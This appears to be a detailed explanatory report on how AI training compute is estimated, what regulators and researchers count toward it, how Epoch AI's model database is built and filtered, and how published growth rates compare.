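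"Computing power" could also mean chip-hours, which would not convert to FLOP at the usual rate because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers one token at a time. Chips generally have lower utilization when doing this than when processing text in bulk.

The published hours and FLOP allow a rough check. At the dense 16-bit rating, 246 million H100-hours could deliver at most

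2.46×10^8 × 3,600 s × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s = 8.8×10^26 FLOP.

A total of 5×10^26 FLOP would then mean an average utilization of 57%, which is above the usual 30–50% and surprising for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning. If xAI trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, utilization would need to be only 29%. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the same chip-hours would give 3.5×10^26 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3. So the estimate for the largest known training run could easily be off by a third or more, even if the number of chip-hours is right.

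Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. It derives both figures from the same 246 million hours, so neither is an independent check on the compute.

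## What counts as part of a training run?

Both estimation methods require deciding which computing to count as part of a model's training. Before a release, developers test designs on small models, abandon some runs partway, generate training text with other models and refine the model in several more stages. Epoch AI's guide defines training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. This definition excludes failed attempts, but it doesn't specify how to treat a base model trained by another company or text generated by another model.

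### Experiments, failed runs and searches

In 2018, OpenAI drew a much wider boundary for one entry on its chart, a neural architecture search. In such a search, a program proposes network designs, trains each one briefly and uses the results to propose better ones. OpenAI counted all 12,800 networks that the program trained:

12,800 networks × 50 epochs × 50,000 images × 10^10 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 = 1.9×10^21 FLOP

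As a check, estimating the search's compute from chip time (800 K40 chips for 28 days at 33% utilization) gives 2.7×10^21 FLOP. Training one of the networks took 1.5×10^17 FLOP, less than a third of AlexNet's total, while the whole search took nearly 4,000 times as much as AlexNet. Counting the whole search instead of one network changes this entry by 4.1 orders of magnitude, far more than any plausible mistake about utilization or number format would.

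Epoch AI's database would leave the search out, because Epoch AI counts the final run plus pretraining and any pretrained base models used as components. Counting the search makes sense because it improved the final network and someone had to pay for it. But leaving it out also makes sense, because the next developer can copy a good design from the paper without repeating the search. The same arguments apply to hyperparameter search, in which developers try out settings such as the size of each training step. Papers often don't report how many settings the developers tried, so if a dataset included this work, differences between its entries would mostly reflect how much each paper disclosed.

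The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and treat such experiments as contributions to the field in general. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training.

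An automated search fits the Commission's exclusion poorly, because software picks the winning design. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a strict reader could include all 12,800 networks. The same doubt would apply to any series of experiments that an AI system ran and interpreted by itself.

Excluding discarded branches also creates an odd incentive. A developer could train ten full-size models, release the best and report a tenth of the compute. The Commission does count discarded work when a developer generates data. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10.

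### How much compute goes to final runs?

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's 2024 spending on cloud compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models. Press reports put the spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the research costs were spread over two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and about $5 billion for training and research together.

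The largest final run was GPT-4.5's, which cost about $390 million at the geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for price ($1.50 to $3 per H100-hour), cluster size and duration. For the other models, including GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and the o-series of reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated ranges of FLOP instead. The midpoints of those ranges add about $65 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. Final runs then account for about 9% of the $5 billion, and for less than 40% even with every range at its high end.

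The rest presumably paid for experiments, failed runs and models that OpenAI had not yet released. The proportions are rough, partly because the spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and so include projections for the end of the year. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, either. The figures also cover only one company in one year.

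Estimates of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 cast doubt on some assumptions in forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training released models, with the rest going to inference, research and other uses. In 2024, training released models accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's $6.8 billion in compute spending, and less than 30% even at the high end of the estimates.

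### Base models and fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a narrower set of examples. In Epoch AI's database, the training compute total for such a model includes the base model's pretraining, and a separate column records the fine-tuning compute. Epoch AI relies on the developer's description to decide what is fine-tuning, unless the paper clearly shows a pretrained model entering a distinct phase of training.

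Including the base model's compute makes sense for a measure of capability, since most of what the fine-tuned model can do comes from pretraining. But the totals for different models then can't be added up. If ten companies each fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, their ten entries sum to at least 3.8×10^26, although Meta trained the base model only once.

Fine-tuning on examples of good answers usually takes little compute. For the same Llama model, Erben and colleagues assumed 1,000 tokens per example, 9,000 training steps and 16,000 examples per step:

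6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1,000 × 9,000 × 16,000 = 3.5×10^23 FLOP

This is about 1% of pretraining. The number of examples per step is a guess based on the pretraining batch size, so the true share could well be several times smaller or larger.

The factor of 6 is too high if the developer freezes some of the weights, so that training leaves them unchanged. Skipping the gradients for those weights saves 2 FLOP per frozen weight per token. The computer still has to run the forward pass and usually has to pass gradients through the frozen layers to reach trainable layers below them. Training then takes about (4 × all weights + 2 × trainable weights) × tokens FLOP, so freezing 99% of a model reduces the compute by only a third.

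Deciding what to count is harder when a developer combines several base models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission includes the compute behind all the weights that go into a combined model, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum does the same if the developer trains the combination further as a whole. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25, arguing that joining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

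### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for a language model alternates between two steps. The model generates answers, which a program or another model scores, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating text takes the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes 6. If a model with N active parameters generates T tokens and learns from a fraction f of them, the compute is

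C ≈ (2 + 6f) · N · T.

If the model learns from every token once, the total is 8NT, and generation accounts for a quarter of it. If the developer keeps only one token in ten for learning, the total falls to 2.6NT, and generation's share rises to 77%. Applying 6ND to only those tokens would give 0.6NT, too low by a factor of 4.3. The formula leaves out the compute used to score the answers and the extra attention operations in long answers.

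Generation takes a larger share of the chip time than of the FLOP. Suppose the model learns from every token, and the chips reach 40% utilization when learning but only 10% when generating. Generation would then take 57% of the chip-hours for 25% of the FLOP. A chip-time estimate that uses one utilization figure for the whole run could be far off.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is an early example of a training run in which generating the data took most of the compute. It learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it used its network to evaluate many possible continuations, and the result of this search became a training example. According to Erben and colleagues, generating a move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11, or 540 times less. If learning from a position takes as much compute as three forward passes, the program ran its network about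 1,600 times per move. Leaving out self-play would remove 99.8% of the run's compute. This choice affects the 300,000-fold increase that OpenAI reported in 2018, because AlphaGo Zero is its endpoint.

Erben and colleagues argue for counting self-play as part of training because the games depended on the program's strength at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different network. The same reasoning applies to answers that a language model generates during its own reinforcement learning.

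It gives a mixed result for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a pool of models wrote the answers and another model graded them. Erben and colleagues leave out both steps because other developers could reuse the graded answers. They count the training itself, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a forward pass through a frozen copy of the model, at 2:

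8 × 4.05×10^11 parameters × 1.5×10^8 tokens = 4.9×10^20 FLOP

Training the whole model took about 4×10^25 FLOP, so this stage added roughly a thousandth of a percent to the compute. The stage raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

### How large is the share in reasoning models?

Reinforcement learning takes a much larger share of compute in reasoning models than in earlier models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when European legislators were drafting the AI Act. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training, the stages after pretraining, took about 20% of training compute. They note that they would probably not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

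At the time, DeepSeek was the only leading developer of reasoning models to have shared details of how it divided its compute. For OpenAI's o-series, Epoch AI had to assume a range of 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. xAI reported a tenfold increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which suggests rapid growth but doesn't show the share.

These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and the share may have grown a lot since. If it has, a total based on parameters and pretraining tokens is no longer a close approximation. Such a total is too low by a factor of 1.25 when the share is 20%, and by a factor of two when it is 50%.

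### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or images produced by other models. Since the model that produces the data is often much larger than the new model, generating the data can take more compute than training on it.

Suppose a generator with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train a model with 10 billion parameters:

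- Writing the data: 2 × 4×10^11 × 10^13 = 8×10^24 FLOP
- Training on it: 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6×10^22 FLOP

When a model is trained on synthetic data, the European Commission would count the compute used to generate the data as well as the compute used to train the model, which in one example comes to 8.1×10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the training compute, which is 1/134 of that total. They compare reusable synthetic data to text written by people, which nobody converts to FLOP, and point out that it is hard to audit a dataset for synthetic text or to tell which model wrote it. They also want to treat companies that buy such data the same as those that make their own. However, they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

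The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. If the developer in the example used a public dataset that another group had generated in the same way, its total would fall from 8.1×10^24 to 6×10^22 FLOP, although the resulting model would be the same.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In one common form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Take a teacher with 200 billion active parameters that took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, and a student with 10 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens. There are three defensible totals for the student:

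| What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6×10^23 |
| Also running the teacher on the training text | 4.6×10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 5.5×10^25 |

Only the last is above the European threshold of 10^25. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude the teacher's training, though Erben and colleagues count the compute for running a frozen teacher. Leaving out the teacher's training avoids counting the same run again for every student that learns from it, but a model that owes much of its ability to a very large run can then have a small total.

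Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, raise the same issue. The Commission excludes their training. Erben and colleagues generally exclude it too, except for models that improve each other during training, because neither would give the same training signal without the other.

### What the laws count

Legislators have had to settle some of these questions because compute thresholds determine who must publish safety plans or report incidents. The table compares four measures.

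| Measure | Threshold | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | All compute meant to improve capabilities before release | In application since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Also some models distilled from those above the threshold | Signed in December 2025 with amendments agreed |
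| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No list of activities | Rescinded in January 2025 |

The European rules are the most detailed. They presume that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability, and its developer must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct totals. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For models below that level, the developer counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. This second definition applies to the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose.

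A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and even post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's, at a quarter of pretraining compute, would be below the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. That enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

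California's list is shorter, naming reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but not synthetic data or distillation. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature originally used the cost of training instead of revenue, and it included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

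Executive Order 14110 simply referred to the computing power used to train a model. Epoch AI cites the order as an example of the standard approach, which is to add up compute across stages of training, but thinks such rules often fail to account for distillation, synthetic data, reward models and the post-training of reasoning models.

Whether a law covers a model can depend on which computation counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5×10^25 to generate answers in reinforcement learning and 2×10^25 to learn from them. The total is 1.05×10^26, just above California's threshold of 10^26, but without the generated answers it is 9×10^25. "Reinforcement learning" most naturally includes both steps, but California's definition isn't explicit about this.

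The main amendments of 2026 did not change the European threshold. The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

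Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning report that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. They forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

### Can anyone check the totals?

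*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary system all rely on figures from developers, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies could provide a partial check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a provider estimates how much compute each customer has used. This total is an upper bound on the compute used in any single run by that customer on the provider's machines.

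The bound would often be loose. OpenAI's $5 billion of training and research compute in 2024 was about 13 times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run. A provider that saw only the total could tell that OpenAI was able to train a model above the threshold, but not whether it had done so or which experiments the rules allowed it to leave out.

### Proposals for common accounting rules

Under the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations, developers leave out discarded branches and may use approximations that change total compute by less than 5%. They should count separately trained models as one only if the models were also trained together at least in part, so a chatbot and its separate safety filter count as two. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best one in each period, such as six months.

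Erben and colleagues build on these rules and propose a test for techniques that don't exist yet. Their test counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for them.

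The table shows where the two proposals differ from the Commission's rules for systemic risk.

| Does it count? | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned experiments | No | No | No |
| Several base models joined into one | All, if trained further together | Largest only, for a mixture of experts | All |
| Answers generated in reinforcement learning | Not specified | Yes | Yes, under the general rule |
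| Writing private synthetic data | Not specified | No | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Writing public synthetic data | Not specified | No | No |
| Running a distillation teacher | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Training a distillation teacher | Not specified | No | No |

The Forum's members are among the companies the thresholds are meant to cover, and several of its rules reduce what they would have to report. That doesn't make the rules wrong, and Erben and colleagues, who wrote for the Commission's research service, agree with the Forum on discarded branches. The brief's greater weakness is that it has no explicit rule for synthetic data, distillation or the answers generated in reinforcement learning, which are the cases where totals differ most.

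Erben and colleagues' 20% allowance is also generous near a threshold. A developer that left out a fifth of a 1.2×10^25 FLOP run would report 9.6×10^24, which is below a threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues consider the allowance acceptable because thresholds work on a scale of orders of magnitude, but a developer's legal duties change at an exact number.

They also want developers to estimate compute from both chip time and parameters, then average the two results. The main text specifies the geometric mean, but the annex specifies the harmonic mean. The two means are usually close, but they can fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. For estimates of 8×10^24 and 1.3×10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02×10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9×10^24.

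Other objections are about how a rule would affect developers' behaviour. Counting all the compute behind merged models could discourage developers from merging them, even though merging rarely increases capability in proportion to the compute. Exempting safety training would avoid a rule that might penalise careful developers, but Erben and colleagues oppose the exemption because the same techniques often improve capabilities too. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These are easier to separate because they don't change the model.

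A more basic objection is that compute cannot track capability, wherever the boundary is drawn, when a small amount of well-chosen training has a large effect. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% of the original training compute, less than the Forum's 5% margin for approximations.

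## Which datasets record training compute, and how do they choose models?

Most published charts of training compute draw on Epoch AI's database of AI models. In November 2026 it listed 3,731 models, of which 1,429 had a compute figure. The database grew out of several much smaller collections, whose compilers chose models by different rules.

### From 15 models to 3,731

OpenAI's 2018 chart covered 15 systems. OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. It usually confirmed the details with the researchers who had built the system. It ignored ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, according to the chart's original caption, reproduced by the research group AI Impacts. Because a system had to use a lot of compute to qualify, results that used little, such as the 2017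 Transformer, had no effect on the trend.

A 2019 addendum extended the chart back to the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. OpenAI rebuilt some of the old models in code to count their operations. Many of the papers omitted details of the computers involved, so OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Sevilla and colleagues count ten added papers and mention a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that added seven newer models.

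The dataset that Epoch AI has expanded since 2022 had 123 "milestone" models that year, each with an estimate of the compute used in its final training run. It incorporated, with permission, parts of three other collections: Akronomicon, a leaderboard of large models; Computer Progress, which tracked compute and performance on common benchmarks; and AI Tracker, which recorded what modern models could do.

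| Dataset | Date | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2018 | 15 |
| OpenAI's addendum | November 2019 | 10 more |
| Sevilla and colleagues | February 2022 | 123 |
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | Over 3,000 |
| Epoch AI | June 2026 | 3,545 |
| Epoch AI | November 2026 | 3,731 |

The total has grown thirtyfold since 2022, but the number of compute figures has grown only about twelvefold, from 123 to 1,429. Epoch AI collected many of the newer entries for other purposes, such as research on biology or algorithmic progress, and it flags only 1,128 of the 3,731 models as notable. According to Epoch AI's changelog, the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025.

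### Publications that reuse the data

Charts from several publications agree with Epoch AI's because they use its data. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and notes that the dataset is not a census. Our World in Data's interactive chart, *Notable AI models*, uses data retrieved on 26 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in 2024, lists an article in *The Economist* as another use of the data.

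*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of which models scientists use, started from a snapshot of 2,100 models. The snapshot was missing the sizes of many models, and some of its entries were optimisation algorithms or architectures rather than models, so the researchers had to filter it and fill the gaps themselves.

Different units can make the shared origin harder to see. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gave the figures in petaFLOP, while its current chart uses FLOP. The AI Index still uses petaFLOP, so Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP appears there as 5×10^11 petaFLOP (1 petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP).

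Epoch AI's database also draws on about a dozen other sources of models, which Owen and Rahman thank in its acknowledgements. They include OpenAI's 2018 post, the code-sharing sites Papers With Code and Hugging Face, and a Stanford list of foundation models. If one of these sources gives the same compute figure as Epoch AI, one may have copied the other. An independent check requires a figure from the developer or a new calculation from the model's technical report.

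### What a record contains

The table shows how many of the 3,731 models have an entry in each of the fields most relevant to compute, according to Epoch AI.

| Field | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence label | 3,535 | 95% |
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Method used to estimate compute | 1,449 | 39% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
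| Passes through the data (epochs) | 809 | 22% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Fine-tuning compute | 260 | 7% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Model FLOP utilization | 63 | 2% |
| Hardware FLOP utilization | 25 | 1% |

So few entries record utilization that only a handful of models show how efficiently chips ran in a given year. Calculating the missing values from compute, chips and training time can give wrong results for fine-tuned models, because the compute figure includes the base model's pretraining, while the training time excludes it if the base model was already public. For example, if pretraining took 9×10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning took 10^24, dividing the total of 10^25 by the most FLOP the chips could have performed during fine-tuning would give a utilization ten times too high. The database names a base model for 709 entries.

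The confidence label can also mislead, because it does not always refer to compute. It appears on 3,535 records, and at least 2,106 of these have no compute figure, so their labels must refer to the parameter count or the dataset size.

Older copies of Epoch's database give the size of a language model's text dataset in words and count each item once, however many times training repeated it, according to the *Epoch Database Guide*. To use such an entry as D in 6ND, a reader has to convert words to tokens and multiply by the number of epochs, which is missing for 78% of models. Older copies also give costs in 2020 dollars, while the current version uses 2023 dollars.

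Some release dates are approximate. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. The free-text notes, where staff explain their reasoning, are often the most useful field for checking an estimate. The notes for Llama 2-70B, for example, include both the chip-time and 6ND calculations. About 45% of records have notes.

### What makes a model notable

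Epoch AI's database includes only models that are reliably documented, have a learning component and have been trained. It lists the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, although no paper was devoted to it. It leaves out a historically important work on the theory of such systems because the work describes no trained model.

Notability is another label, and its definition has changed. In September 2025, Epoch AI's public page *Data on AI Models* (2025) had two definitions, one with a cost criterion and one without. The July 2026 version still has both.

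| Source | Citation bar | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Over 1,000 | Historical importance, major advance in performance, notable use |
| *Epoch Database Guide*, early 2024 | Over 1,000 | Historical relevance, advance on a recognised benchmark, significant use |
| Public page, 2025 and 2026 | Over 1,000 | The same, plus a cost above $1 million in one definition |
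| Documentation, June 2026 | Over 5,000 | Historical significance, best performance, over a million monthly users, high training cost, staff discretion |

A model with 2,000 citations and no other grounds for notability is notable under the first three rules but not under the last. The threshold is probably 5,000 citations now, since the documentation is more detailed than the public page and repeats that number in a worked example. I would also check the notability field, which records the criteria each model met.

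The threshold for the cost criterion is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. If that model is Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million, the threshold is now $4.9 million. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether a model that met an earlier, lower threshold keeps its label. The criterion also means that models can be included because they used a lot of compute, even though people use the dataset to study how compute has grown.

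Epoch AI normally judges performance by whether a model has the best result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication. Staff can accept other evidence, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model whose developers compared it with competing systems on a weather database.

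Few models collect thousands of citations in their first months, so new ones mostly have to qualify by performance, use or cost. For the same reason, Sevilla and colleagues chose models from 2020 onward by judgement. They also dropped five of their 123 models, most of them in novel areas such as poker and hide-and-seek, from the trend analysis for using unusually little compute. They first picked these outliers by eye and then set a statistical threshold that would exclude them.

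### Frontier models and large-scale models

Epoch AI defines a frontier model by its rank in training compute on the day of its release. The cutoff is the top 10 in its documentation overview of June 2026 and on its public page of July 2026, but the top 5 in its list of fields of November 2026. The definition probably changed between July and November, but the changelog can't confirm this because its latest entry is from July 2025. The top-5 definition covers 138 models. The choice of cutoff affects growth rates, so any figure for "frontier models" needs the cutoff next to it.

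Later edits to the dataset can change a model's rank even if its own estimate stays the same. If Epoch AI finds another large model from 2021, or raises its estimate for one already listed, a model released soon afterwards can drop from fifth place to sixth. Models without a compute figure can't be ranked by compute.

"Large-scale" has a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The corresponding field also includes models that may have reached it, and covers 521 in total.

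### Which models are missing?

Only 215 (6%) of the 3,545 models in Epoch AI's dataset in June 2026 dated from before 2010. Epoch AI found these early models mainly in textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search, so they are mostly systems that later authors chose to mention. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 language entries and 536 vision entries, compared with 131 and 152 for 2010 to 2018. Coverage of specialised areas such as audio is probably worse in all periods.

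Some of the newest models are missing because Epoch AI has not added them yet. It runs an automated web search every week and aims to add major releases within days (two weeks, according to its public page), but less prominent models can take months. The last few months of any snapshot therefore overrepresent well-known models, which are often large.

When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that took the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. The older database kept some smaller versions but marked them for exclusion from statistics, so that one architecture wouldn't count many times. This selection suits the study of trends, but the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of training runs. Epoch AI also warns that models well below the frontier are less likely to qualify as notable or to have public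 documentation, so its counts of models above a compute threshold become less complete as the frontier advances.

Sevilla and colleagues listed two more biases in their sample, toward work published in English and toward academic papers. Companies may also train large models that they never announce.

### Leading companies disclose less

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these figures, researchers cannot use either of the two main methods to estimate training compute from published data.

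*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their disclosures. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, and training compute was among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in the set of companies, which included xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. But some companies did stop reporting. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed training compute of 6×10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

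Developers that release their models' weights don't always report training compute. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 such releases against a strict standard for reporting the final run's compute, and only two met it. They also compared successive releases on four questions about compute, and found ten cases where a developer stopped meeting a requirement and six where a developer started meeting one.

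Outsiders can still usually make a 6ND estimate of training compute for these releases, because they can read the parameter count from the weights, and 37 of the 41 releases disclosed the size of their training data. Compute is harder to estimate for closed models, which include most of the largest models.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined disclosure across 754 notable models in Epoch AI's data. Because its focus was energy and emissions, it counted published compute or open weights as indirect disclosure. By that measure, 17% of models from 2010 to 2018 disclosed useful information. Disclosure became more common until 2022, but by early 2025 most new notable models disclosed none.

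The effect is clear in a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 of 33 models it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. Only one figure, Inflection-2's, came from the developer's announcement. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no figure, only an argument that they were probably above that threshold. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The AI Index describes compute as something outsiders can estimate independently, which is true of Llama 3.1, but for many closed models the estimate is little more than an inference from performance.

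### Figures change after publication

Epoch AI updates its download files daily, adding old and new models and revising estimates. For example, the list above gave 5.2×10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth but marked the number as preliminary because Meta was still training the model.

Late additions may explain a discrepancy in the AI Index. The downloadable chapter counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter counts 59 and 35. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference, but a later snapshot of the data would produce a similar one. The chapter also counts 95 notable models worldwide in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. Adding the web page's 14 extra models would reverse that decline, unless 2024 gained a similar number.

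In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals. Before then, "Likely" meant that staff had most of the key information but had assumed some inputs, so a label in an older copy of the dataset doesn't imply a particular margin of error.

Anyone can report a mistake in the data. Under the older guide, a reviewer who couldn't correct a faulty entry marked it "Wrong", which removed it from the notable models. Sevilla and colleagues received few corrections after publishing their data, which could mean that the estimates were good or that few people checked them.

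### Citing and filtering a snapshot

A citation to "Epoch AI (2025)" doesn't identify the data. The ready-made citation has the year 2025 even for a copy downloaded in June 2026, and only the access date tells the two apart. A usable reference names the file, the date and the filters:

The data come from the all-models file of Epoch AI's "Data on AI Models", downloaded on 26 November 2026. They cover notable models with a compute figure labelled Confident or Likely, and exclude benchmark-based estimates.

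It is best to keep the downloaded file as well, because the public link always leads to the current version. Our World in Data offers dated archive pages, but the "last updated" date on its chart is still March 2025, even though the data are from November 2026.

This Python code applies the filters in the example to a saved copy:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("all_ai_models_2026-11-26.csv")
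method = df["Training compute estimation method"].fillna("")

sample = df[
    df["Training compute (FLOP)"].notna()
    & df["Notability criteria"].notna()
    & df["Confidence"].isin(["Confident", "Likely"])
    & ~method.str.contains("Benchmarks")
]
print(len(sample))
```

The method field has five possible values: reported by the developer, operation counting, hardware, cost and benchmarks. A record can have several, and the code drops any model whose record includes benchmarks. When a figure has several methods, Our World in Data counts it as reported if "Reported" is one of them.

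Filtering makes the remaining figures more reliable but the sample less representative. Of the 33 models on the 10^25 list, 25 had a compute figure, and nine of those figures relied partly on benchmark scores. Dropping those nine models would remove every Google model and leave GPT-4 as the only OpenAI model. Dropping the speculative estimates as well would remove Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Because the filters remove leading closed models in particular, a trend fitted to the filtered data should appear next to one fitted to the full set.

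## How fast has training compute grown, and why do published rates differ?

By most recent estimates, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. Published rates vary much more widely, from a doubling every 3.4 months to less than one doubling in three years. Most of the variation arises because analysts chose different models and years, and matching the samples removes much of it.

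The 3.4-month figure comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 systems. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added newer models and concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, also found a slowdown among the largest models but gave no yearly rate. The table converts the other estimates to growth per year. The intervals are 95% for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% for Epoch AI.

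| Source | Sample | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | Not given | 3.4 |
| OpenAI, addendum | 10 older systems | 1959–2012 | 1.4× | Not given | About 24 |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs | 2018–2021 | Under 1.3× | Not given | Over 36 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 1.3–1.6× | 21.3 |
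| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3× | 5.6 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.6–2.9× | 9.9 |
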